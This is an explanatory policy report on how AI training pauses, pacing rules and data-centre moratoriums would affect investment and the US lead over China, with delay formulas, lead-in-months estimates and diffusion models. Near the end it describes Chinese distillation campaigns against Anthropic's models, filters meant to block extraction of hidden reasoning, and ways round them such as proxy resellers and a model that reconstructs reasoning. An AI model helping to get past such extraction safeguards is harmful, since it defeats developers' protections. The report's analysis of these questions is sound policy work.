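# What pausing AI development or halting data-centre construction would change: effects on investment and leadership

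## What would be paused, and how its effect is judged

A pause on AI development means not training AI models beyond a stated level, for a stated time or until a condition is met. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. By late 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a related bill to halt new data centres in the United States, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Leading House Democrats made a similar call in November, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). On 30 November, the AI company Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

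Much of the debate over these measures is about how much companies would invest in AI and where, and which country or company would lead. Nobody can observe the effect on either outcome directly, because only one future happens. Someone who says that a pause would make the United States lose its lead is comparing a future with the pause to a future without it, called the baseline. This is a counterfactual claim, meaning a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

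### From money to a national lead

AI companies and their cloud suppliers spend money on specialised chips, data centres and electricity, which together make up compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. The most capable models at any time are called frontier models, and the country whose companies have the best models holds the national lead. Customers pay to use these models, and that revenue, along with money from investors who hope for more of it, pays for the next round of chips.

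In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a laboratory's compute among three uses: serving customers (inference), research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so a rule that limits one frees capacity for the others. The stock of chips is also growing quickly. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

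A country's advantage in producing AI computing power shrinks by the time it shows up in model quality. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts the American advantage over China in producing this computing power at 50 to 100 times. The advantage in computing power that each side can use is only about tenfold, because Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others, obtain some through intermediaries and rent more through foreign cloud services. The think tank attributes a US lead of roughly eight months in model quality to that tenfold advantage.

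Part of the remaining loss comes from diffusion, the flow of knowledge from leader to follower through publications, staff moves, imitation, theft and distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which saves the follower much of the compute the leader used. The Institute for Progress quotes a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. The companies behind such an estimate have an interest in protection from copying, so the figure is best read only as a claim about the size of the effect.

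### Where each proposal acts

A training pause would restrict the use of compute to train models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would define it by a ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations in one training run, and notes that regulatory proposals often cite 10<sup>25</sup>. Regulators would have to keep revising the ceiling, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Companies could still buy chips and serve customers during the pause. This leads to the worry about compute overhang, which is that computing capacity would accumulate during the pause and progress would jump when training resumed. The blog Astral Codex Ten set out this worry in *Pause For Thought*, its account of a 2023 debate.

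The term "training pause" doesn't specify what happens to the idle chips. Gan distinguishes a pause that gives all compute to customers from one that moves the freed research compute into safety work. The difference matters for investment because more capacity for paying customers could reduce the revenue lost from delaying a model.

Other researchers would intervene earlier, at chip production. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of one research group propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would phase out the older training chips as the new kind arrived. Spending on chips could continue under this plan, but training capacity would fall rather than accumulate.

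Pacing means slowing frontier development by rule without stopping it. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a July 2026 statement in its favour. The signatories asked for the tools to slow down, not for a pause, as The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The Institute for Progress uses the word more narrowly, to mean setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of AI research done by AI systems and having companies that pass one shift talent and compute into applications or safety. Gan takes numerical examples from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One reserves 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Another requires a laboratory to do its research with models at least nine months old.

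A data-centre moratorium is a temporary ban on permitting, connecting or building data centres above a stated size. It restricts buildings and power, which must be in place before a model can be trained. Laboratories can keep training in their existing centres, so the ban first reduces construction spending and causes a shortage of compute only when the blocked centres would have opened. That shortage affects every use of compute, including medicine, business software and safety research, an objection the Institute for Progress has raised. A moratorium also holds back computing capacity that would continue to accumulate during a training pause.

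A company's voluntary delay also acts on training, but it applies only to that company. Anthropic moved its training run from November to January and added a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve its successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Smaller-scale research continues inside the company and will make up part of the delay, as UA.News noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The six-week postponement will therefore probably set progress back by less than six weeks.

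### The parts of a counterfactual claim

Senator John Fetterman answered the data-centre bill with the words "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." Anyone who wants to test that claim has to fill in six parts:

1. the baseline, meaning what American companies would have built and trained without the ban;
2. what the rule restricts;
3. whom it binds;
4. how long it lasts;
5. how everyone else responds;
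6. which outcome counts, and at what date.

The bill supplies some of them. It restricts new data centres, applies to builders in the United States and lasts until national safeguards are in place, with no fixed end date. In his sentence, Fetterman names an outcome, the lead, but gives no date for it and does not say what Chinese companies would do in the meantime.

The effect of a pause is hard to judge because the baseline, what would have happened without the pause, keeps changing. If compute doubles every six months, a company that holds its capacity level for a year ends with a quarter of what it would have had. The baseline also includes delays that companies choose themselves. A law that forbade training in December 2026 would have changed little at Anthropic, which had already postponed its training run.

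The fifth part alone can reverse an answer. Suppose country A leads country B by four months and stops all training for six. If B carries on at its old speed, it draws level after four months and is two months ahead when A restarts. If B stops as well, A restarts with its four-month lead intact. If B carries on but had relied on copying A for half its progress, and loses that half at once, it makes only three months' progress in six, and A restarts one month ahead.

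### Which investment, and which lead

A pause can affect the amount, location and timing of investment differently. If a state halts $10 billion of data-centre construction and developers build $7 billion of it in other states, the relocation share (the part of halted construction built elsewhere) is 70 percent. During the ban, the state loses $10 billion of investment and the country loses $3 billion. If developers return to build the remaining $3 billion when the ban ends two years later, the country's five-year total is unchanged, but that capacity arrives late. A headline figure of "$10 billion lost" would therefore describe only the state's loss during the ban.

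Leadership also comes in several kinds. A country's lead in model quality depends on how its best model compares with other countries' best, whichever company made it. An American company that voluntarily delays its work can therefore fall behind its domestic rivals without changing the American lead over China. A country's lead in use depends on how widely its firms and public bodies put AI to work. A pause that shifted computing power from research to customers might narrow a country's lead in model quality but widen its lead in use.

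### How to measure a lead in months

A lead is the time, in months, by which one side's best model precedes a rival's model of equal capability. To measure it one needs a common scale, and the usual choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. No single test will do, since older models score near zero on hard tests and newer ones score near the maximum on easy tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index. They assign each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and they choose the values that best fit the published scores according to

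score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that overlap with both. The 2025 analysis covered 179 models, 38 tests and 1,324 scores. The published index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and draws on tests of coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, as the audit *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes.

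Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail US ones by taking the best Chinese model each day and working out how long ago the leading US model last scored the same or lower. It counts scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. Ho and colleagues judged the leading companies to be closer together than that, probably a few months apart.

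These figures are less certain than a count of months suggests. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 146.8 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, at 144.6. The error ranges of the two scores overlap, although the models were released more than seven months apart. A single score also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images, so a different mix of tests would give a different lead. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a halt to training would affect it months later, when the expected releases failed to appear.

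Catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present level if the leader stops. It can differ from the lead, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a follower that is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, because it has less and less to copy as it closes in. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in only 4.4 months. A leader that is seven months ahead would therefore not necessarily still be ahead after a six-month pause.

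### What can count as evidence

No government has yet imposed a general halt on frontier training, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers such as Gan use models to work out what follows from stated assumptions, which often come from expert judgement. Gan describes his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what countries can do. He took the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose his model's settings to reproduce it, so his paper does not independently confirm that figure. If the figure is right, his model implies that about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

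Earlier halts provide evidence of real behaviour rather than assumptions, but they match an AI pause less closely. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists dealt with the risks of new DNA techniques, and adds that commercial rivals hold back less readily than scientific ones. A precedent from a field without a commercial race is weak evidence of how competitors would respond to an AI pause.

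Before-and-after comparisons use investment or model releases on either side of an actual restriction. They mislead when an analyst takes the earlier level as the baseline, because AI spending could rise throughout a moratorium and still end below the level it would have reached without one. Comparing with similar places that imposed no ban helps, but if projects move to a neighbouring place used for comparison, the ban raises that place's total, and the gap between the two overstates the country's overall loss.

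## How much delay a pause causes, and how much is made up afterwards

A six-month pause delays a laboratory's next model by six months, but it usually delays later models by less. The laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing while training is stopped, so it resumes with more compute and develops those later models faster. Anyone estimating how a pause affects a lead therefore has to specify which later model they mean.

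### Why later milestones slip by less

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan derives an exact formula for this recovery. In his scenario a laboratory's compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to research, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast, and the laboratory's research capacity doubles every twelve months. Better models speed up research too, but in his model that boost depends only on how capable the models are, so a pause postpones it without changing its size. A pause therefore costs the laboratory a fixed amount of research, which it has to make up before it reaches any later milestone:

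exp(*γt*<sub>p</sub>) = exp(*γt*<sub>0</sub>) + exp(*γz*) × (exp(*γδ*) − 1)

Here exp(*x*) means the number e raised to the power *x*, and all dates are in months from a common start. The symbols are:

- *t*<sub>0</sub>, the date at which the laboratory would reach the milestone without a pause;
- *t*<sub>p</sub>, the date at which it reaches the milestone with the pause;
- *z*, the date at which the pause begins;
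- *δ*, the length of the pause;
- *γ*, the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is ln 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.058, when capacity doubles every year.

The last term is the research the laboratory forgoes while it waits. The formula assumes that all research stops during the pause, then resumes with the same share of compute as before.

Suppose the laboratory stops for six months at month 6 and has a milestone due at month 18. The first term on the right is 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.83. The forgone research is 2<sup>0.5</sup> × (2<sup>0.5</sup> − 1), or about 0.59. Their sum is about 3.41, or 2<sup>1.77</sup>, so the laboratory reaches the milestone after 1.77 years. That is month 21.3, about 3.3 months late.

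Counting the work gives the same answer. One unit is the research that the laboratory can do in a month at its starting capacity. The milestone takes about 31.7 units, and the laboratory has finished 7.2 of them when it stops. Without the pause, it would finish the remaining 24.5 units in 12 months. When it restarts at month 12, its capacity is 41 percent higher than when it stopped, so it needs 9.3 months.

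The delay keeps shrinking after that. In the same example, the delay is six months for a milestone due just after month 6, 4.4 months for one due at month 12, 2.4 months for one due at month 24 and 1.2 months for one due at month 36. In Gan's own example, a twelve-month pause at the start of an 18-month period of development delays the next milestone by the full twelve months and the last one by only 5.2 months.

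Gan judges a pause by the largest delay it causes at any milestone, because a rival could overtake the laboratory at any level of capability. By that measure, a six-month pause uses up six months of lead, however much of the delay the laboratory later makes up. The smaller delay that remains after this recovery is the relevant figure for predicting how good the laboratory's models will be in three years.

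For a given growth rate, the remaining delay depends only on how long the pause lasts and how long after its start the milestone was due. A milestone due a year after the start of a six-week pause like the one Anthropic announced would arrive about three weeks late, even if all research stopped during the pause.

These results are sensitive to two numbers that Gan lists as illustrative. If research capacity doubled every two years instead of every year, 4.3 months of delay would remain at month 18. If research speed rose in proportion to compute instead of its square root, 1.9 months would remain. The formula is exact for the model, but the 3.3-month estimate is only as reliable as the assumed growth rate.

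### What else stops during the pause

The formula assumes that chips keep arriving at the old rate and that research stops completely, but both assumptions could be wrong in a real pause. The table applies the same accounting to other cases, again with a six-month pause at month 6 and a milestone due at month 18.

| What happens to compute and research | Milestone arrives (month) | Delay (months) |
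|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing; research continues at half speed | 19.7 | 1.7 |
| Compute keeps growing; research stops | 21.3 | 3.3 |
| Compute grows at half its usual rate during the pause; research stops | 22.6 | 4.6 |
| Compute stands still during the pause, then grows as before; research stops | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| Compute stands still during the pause, then grows at half its usual rate; research stops | 26.0 | 8.0 |

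If chip production stops for as long as research does, the laboratory restarts where it left off and reaches every later milestone a full six months late. If chip production then recovers slowly, the delay becomes longer than the pause and keeps growing.

Continued algorithmic research has the opposite effect. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, the usual assumption was that a pause would slow this research only slightly, because the only obstacle would be having fewer big models to test ideas on. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, identifies two gaps even in a pause that gives all compute to customers. People would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and companies could generate training data in advance to use when the pause ended. The half-speed case in the table is only an illustration, but a ban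 that covered only large training runs would be closer to it than to a full stop.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. In the first, there is an underlying curve of progress, and a laboratory catches up with it as soon as the pause ends. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, and the laboratory stays behind by the length of the pause. *Cruxes for overhang* puts the answer "somewhere in the middle" but doesn't estimate where. One way to find out, it suggests, is to ask how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, most progress comes from accumulated know-how, and a stockpile of chips can't make up for lost research.

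A regulator could also prevent the rebound. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles during a six-month pause. A laboratory that used to spend half its compute on research could afterwards progress as it would have without the pause, but six months later, by spending a quarter of its compute on research. After a year's pause, it would need an eighth. The rest could go to customers or to safety research. If the rule ending the pause doesn't limit how much compute may return to research, the laboratory decides the size of the rebound.

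### When compute grows more slowly for years

The delay caused by a pause shrinks afterwards if the pause doesn't affect chip supplies. But a long freeze on data-centre construction could cause a lasting fall in the growth of compute, and the delay would then increase with each milestone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how large that delay could become.

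The paper measured progress by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Compute also grew exponentially, and the paper examined how far the growth in time horizon depended on it.

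In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Slower compute growth therefore hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. Over the long run the model gives

growth of time horizon = *η* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute,

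where *η* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same, and *r* is the growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes with each 1 percent growth in experimental compute. If *η* and *r* are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To check that *η* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family the algorithms are nearly the same, so differences in performance come mostly from compute. They estimated *η* at about 0.45, which means ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single value of *η* for both families explained 91 percent of the variation within them, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The gains levelled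 off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive, because it covered only two families.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending on compute, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models that complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. For one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off among large models is real, the delays are longer, and models that complete one-week tasks half the time arrive seven years late instead of two.

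Two assumptions make the estimated delays longer. The first is that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This has little effect on the result. With researchers added to the model, whose number at OpenAI had grown by 60 percent a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The second assumption matters more. It is that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more compute. If AI researchers can replace some of the experiments, a shortage of chips would delay progress by less. The data also end in 2025. If horizons have since grown faster for a given growth in compute, models will pass more of these milestones before the slowdown starts, and the delays will be shorter.

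The paper describes its scenario as illustrative, and it is stronger evidence about the relative effects of policies than about specific dates. A policy that lowers the growth of compute for years will probably delay progress more than a training pause that lasts a few months and lets chips accumulate.

### The compute-overhang objection

The accumulated chips are also why people worry about a compute overhang. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the 2023 debate, a sudden jump would be worse than gradual progress because developers would lose the chance to find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before building stronger ones.

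Others in that debate extended the argument to longer pauses. Nora Belrose expected that countries outside the pause would begin to catch up, and that political pressure would then end the pause suddenly rather than in stages. Matthew Barnett thought that an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the whole overhang, or need increasingly harsh international enforcement. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if a long international agreement dissolved, unused compute would be "dry tinder" that could feed very fast progress. It has therefore proposed a deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction".

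In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses "could do more harm than good". Gan notes that Bostrom counts compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. But for many settings of Bostrom's model, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment. A brief pause also gives chips little time to accumulate.

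If compute doubles every six months, the first training run after a six-month pause could be twice as large as the last one before it. With the value of *η* from Whitfill and colleagues, that would lengthen the time horizon by about 37 percent, or roughly three months of progress on the 2019–2025 trend. After a two-year pause, the run could be sixteen times as large, and the gain would equal about thirteen months of progress. On these figures, overhang seems a modest problem after six months and a serious one after several years. The figures are rough because they combine Gan's growth rate with an estimate from two families of models.

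One reply is that a pause could also reduce hardware purchases. Companies buy chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect better models, so orders should fall if a pause lowers those expectations. If compute grows at half its usual rate during the pause, the laboratory restarts with 19 percent more research capacity than it had when it stopped, instead of 41 percent. Gan's model omits this effect because it assumes compute grows whatever the rule.

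Investment could instead rise, however, because companies that expect a short pause have a reason to order chips for the day it ends, and they can keep earning money from existing models in the meantime. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate reserves of possible progress. If powerful AI is close, the model suggests that raising investment or pausing work on software efficiency can greatly increase the top speed of later progress, because more AI systems can then run from the moment they begin to do AI research. This model's parameters are also illustrative. The argument that a pause would reduce hardware buying is therefore weaker for a short pause with a fixed end date than for a long or open-ended one.

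A second reply is that companies keep running their existing models during the pause and researchers learn from how those models fail, so the world is better prepared for the next generation. Gan assumes that half of a laboratory's usual learning about safety needs no dedicated compute and comes, for example, from studying models already in use. This learning would continue even if customers received all the compute. Belrose doubted its value, arguing that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on and that theoretical work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. The disagreement is about how well lessons from today's models apply to stronger ones, which Gan treats as unknown.

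Faster progress after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous. Gan separates the danger of each month spent running a model of a given capability from the danger of each step to a stronger model. A laboratory that advances quickly after a pause takes the same steps but spends fewer months at each dangerous level. In his scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. A twelve-month pause at the start lowers that risk by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory spends the year running a model that is already dangerous. The benefit of the early pause depends on assuming that each step is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about overhang think steps are more dangerous when rushed. If they are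 right, the early pause could also raise the risk.

Evidence from other technologies is inconclusive. AI Impacts concluded that those technologies don't show a hardware overhang. A reader replied that progress in many of them depends mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend on compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

The overhang argument has also been used to argue for speeding up. Some people wanted the smartest AI systems always to need most of the world's computing hardware, so that no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of them, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on AI risk. The page calls racing for this reason suicidal, because nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe. This objection is about the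 danger of racing and doesn't settle how large a rebound would be.

### When each pacing option adds its delay

Two rules can delay AI development by the same number of months but at very different stages. The AI Futures Project cares most about the late stages, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Its four options are a full pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work, a limit on the age of the models used in AI research, and a ceiling on risk.

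Gan simulated versions of all four, from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. He set each rule so that its largest delay is about a year, which makes the timing easy to compare but means the rules are not always as strict as the examples in the original proposal.

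A full pause causes its whole delay at once, at whatever level the laboratory has reached. The laboratory makes up part of that delay afterwards. The AI Futures Project regards a full pause as a stopgap until more precise rules are ready.

Minimum compute shares slow research from the first day onwards, so the delay grows instead of shrinking. Gan's version leaves 7.7 percent of compute for research that makes models more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. With a model of the same capability at the same date, research is about 2.5 times slower. Under his formula, a milestone due at month 6 arrives about 6.5 months late. The laboratory passes the halfway point of the capability range about 11 months late and reaches the end 12 months late, so almost all of the delay arises in the lower half of the range. The AI Futures Project reached the same conclusion with its own model and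 considers it the main weakness of fixed shares.

The age limit would have most of its effect later, when models improve quickly. The nine-month-old models that the proposal would allow in AI research would then be far behind new ones, and research would slow sharply. While models improve slowly, the old ones are almost as good, so the rule causes little delay. The AI Futures Project expects progress under the age limit to be faster than under fixed shares at low levels of capability and slower at high ones. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore expect the rule to cause little delay. In Gan's scenario, it takes an age limit of 21 months to cause a year of delay, so a nine-month limit would cause less than a year.

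A risk ceiling is the last of these measures to take effect. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a ceiling that requires each company to keep its average existential risk below 1 percent a month, as judged by independent assessors. In Gan's simulation, a laboratory running at full speed first exceeds a similar ceiling at about month 13, so the ceiling delays only milestones after that point.

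The delay from a risk ceiling is much harder to predict than the delays from the other options, because a laboratory under the ceiling can advance only as fast as safety research lowers the danger of stronger models. Gan's ceiling causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The delays from the pause and the fixed shares don't depend on that productivity. A government that believes it can give up one year of its lead can therefore choose a pause or a set of shares to fit that limit, but it cannot know in advance whether a risk ceiling will stay within it.

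## Whether a rival catches up when the leader slows

A country that pauses loses its lead only if a rival keeps working and catches up before the pause ends. The policy debate usually assumes that the United States slows down alone and that the rival is China. Whether China would catch up depends on how far behind its laboratories are and how much of their progress comes from following American ones.

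### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI put the average gap from 2023 to 2025 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Estimates made in 2026 vary from about three to about ten months, partly because they compare different things.

In June 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. A comparable Western model had appeared about four months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The true gap was probably larger, because Chinese models tend to do better on tests whose questions are public. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be unintentionally training their models to do well on the public tests.

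A month later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That result covers one skill, so it is weak evidence about the overall gap between Chinese and American models. In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that models anyone can download were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but the estimate doesn't measure the gap between the two countries.

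By November the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate that Chinese models were up to nine months behind, and an Epoch AI comparison of two recent models that put the gap at six to seven months. On an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. The firm had recently changed its tests, which lowered Chinese models' standing somewhat, so part of that difference comes from the change.

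Most of these estimates date a model by its public release, which can understate the American lead. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in September and releases it at once. The release dates are five months apart, but the Chinese company was eight months behind. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argued in December 2026 that this is common, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Its analyst personally estimates that accounting for this adds two months to the American lead.

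Releases are also irregular. scaling01's blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that laboratories launch models only every few weeks or months, so measured progress moves in jumps. If the best Chinese model stays the same for six months, Epoch AI's measure of the gap grows by six months, then drops when the next model appears. A gap of four months at one time and nine at another may therefore reflect release dates more than any change in the laboratories.

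### How much progress depends on the leader

The Institute for Progress has estimated how far behind Chinese laboratories would be if they could not distil American models. According to ChinaTalk, the estimate has three steps:

1. The top US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Given how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
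3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, judging by evidence such as experiments with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the measured gap. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead, and distillation cancels two of them. That agrees with 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. With the tenfold advantage that the Institute has used elsewhere, the lead before distillation would be about 11 months.

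The third step is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at DeepSeek's training of smaller models on R1's outputs. Judged by results on a science test, this took several times less compute than ordinary training, and on a mathematics test it took more than a hundred times less in some comparisons.

A gain that differs so much between two tests is weak evidence about general ability. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that across a broad range of skills distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 29 percent on a mathematics competition test where R1 scored 80 percent. Distillation also can't replace all the trial-and-error training through which models learn to reason, so followers still have to do some of it themselves.

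Other estimates are similar but may not be independent. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Khan also co-wrote the Institute for Progress's August report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which recommends government help against distillation to extend the American lead.

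ChinaTalk expects following the leader to save somewhat more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is only part of the benefit. A laboratory a few months behind can also buy the same specialised training data for much less than the leader paid, and it can read about proven techniques or steal them. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow.

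These figures also give a rough estimate of how long Chinese laboratories would take to catch up if US companies stopped. If compute alone puts them 13 months behind, they could reach today's American level in about 13 months without distillation, and sooner with it. This assumes that their compute and algorithms keep improving at the present rate, which is less likely if they have no new American models to learn from.

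### Distillation campaigns and countermeasures

The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Anthropic had found DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software with little supervision. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a developer can target particular skills by choosing its prompts.

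In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, with Alibaba accounting for 151 million. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and its counts don't measure how much the companies' models improved.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99 percent, and it may lose 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now do so in less than 1 percent.

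ChinaTalk doubts that these measures will be enough. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its coding skills, because developers can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and can test which code works.

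Early signs suggest that the measures are slowing Chinese companies. Zhipu missed its planned November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The delay is the nearest thing to a real test of what happens when a follower loses access to the leader's models. The test is weak because the United States also restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres on 19 November, and because one late release doesn't show how much capability the company lost.

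### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a follower that advances in two ways:

follower's progress per month = *a* + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here *a* is the follower's own research, and *δ* is the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and diffusion adds less each month, until the follower advances only through its own research.

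If *a* stays constant, the follower catches a halted leader after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

months, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that was keeping pace six months behind, and needs 12 months to catch up, must have a *u* of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 80 percent of its initial progress, and *δ* is about 13 percent a month. The table follows such a follower after the leader stops. One unit is the progress that the leader used to make in a month.

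| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Progress per month from own research | Progress per month from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months of the pause and the rest in the next six. A leader that restarts after six months is still 1.9 units ahead. Its lead then grows again, because the follower can keep up only when the gap is wide. A year after the restart, the lead is back to about 5.2 units.

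Gan's full model also includes growth in compute and faster research as models improve. In this model, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. That share depends on both the assumed lead and the assumed catch-up time. In the simpler version, with the catch-up time kept at 12 months, the share rises to 94 percent if the lead is four months and falls to 58 percent if the lead is eight months.

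### Slowing down without stopping

In the same model, with constant speeds, a leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion fades to nothing as the follower draws level. In the example above, if the leader slowed to half speed, its lead would shrink from 6 units and level off at about 2.2. From that point, the follower could catch a halted leader in about 6.8 months instead of 12.

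In Gan's full calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed when both have equally capable models. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader can match the follower and keep its lead by devoting about 0.86 percent of its compute to making models more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it devotes only 0.5 percent, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months.

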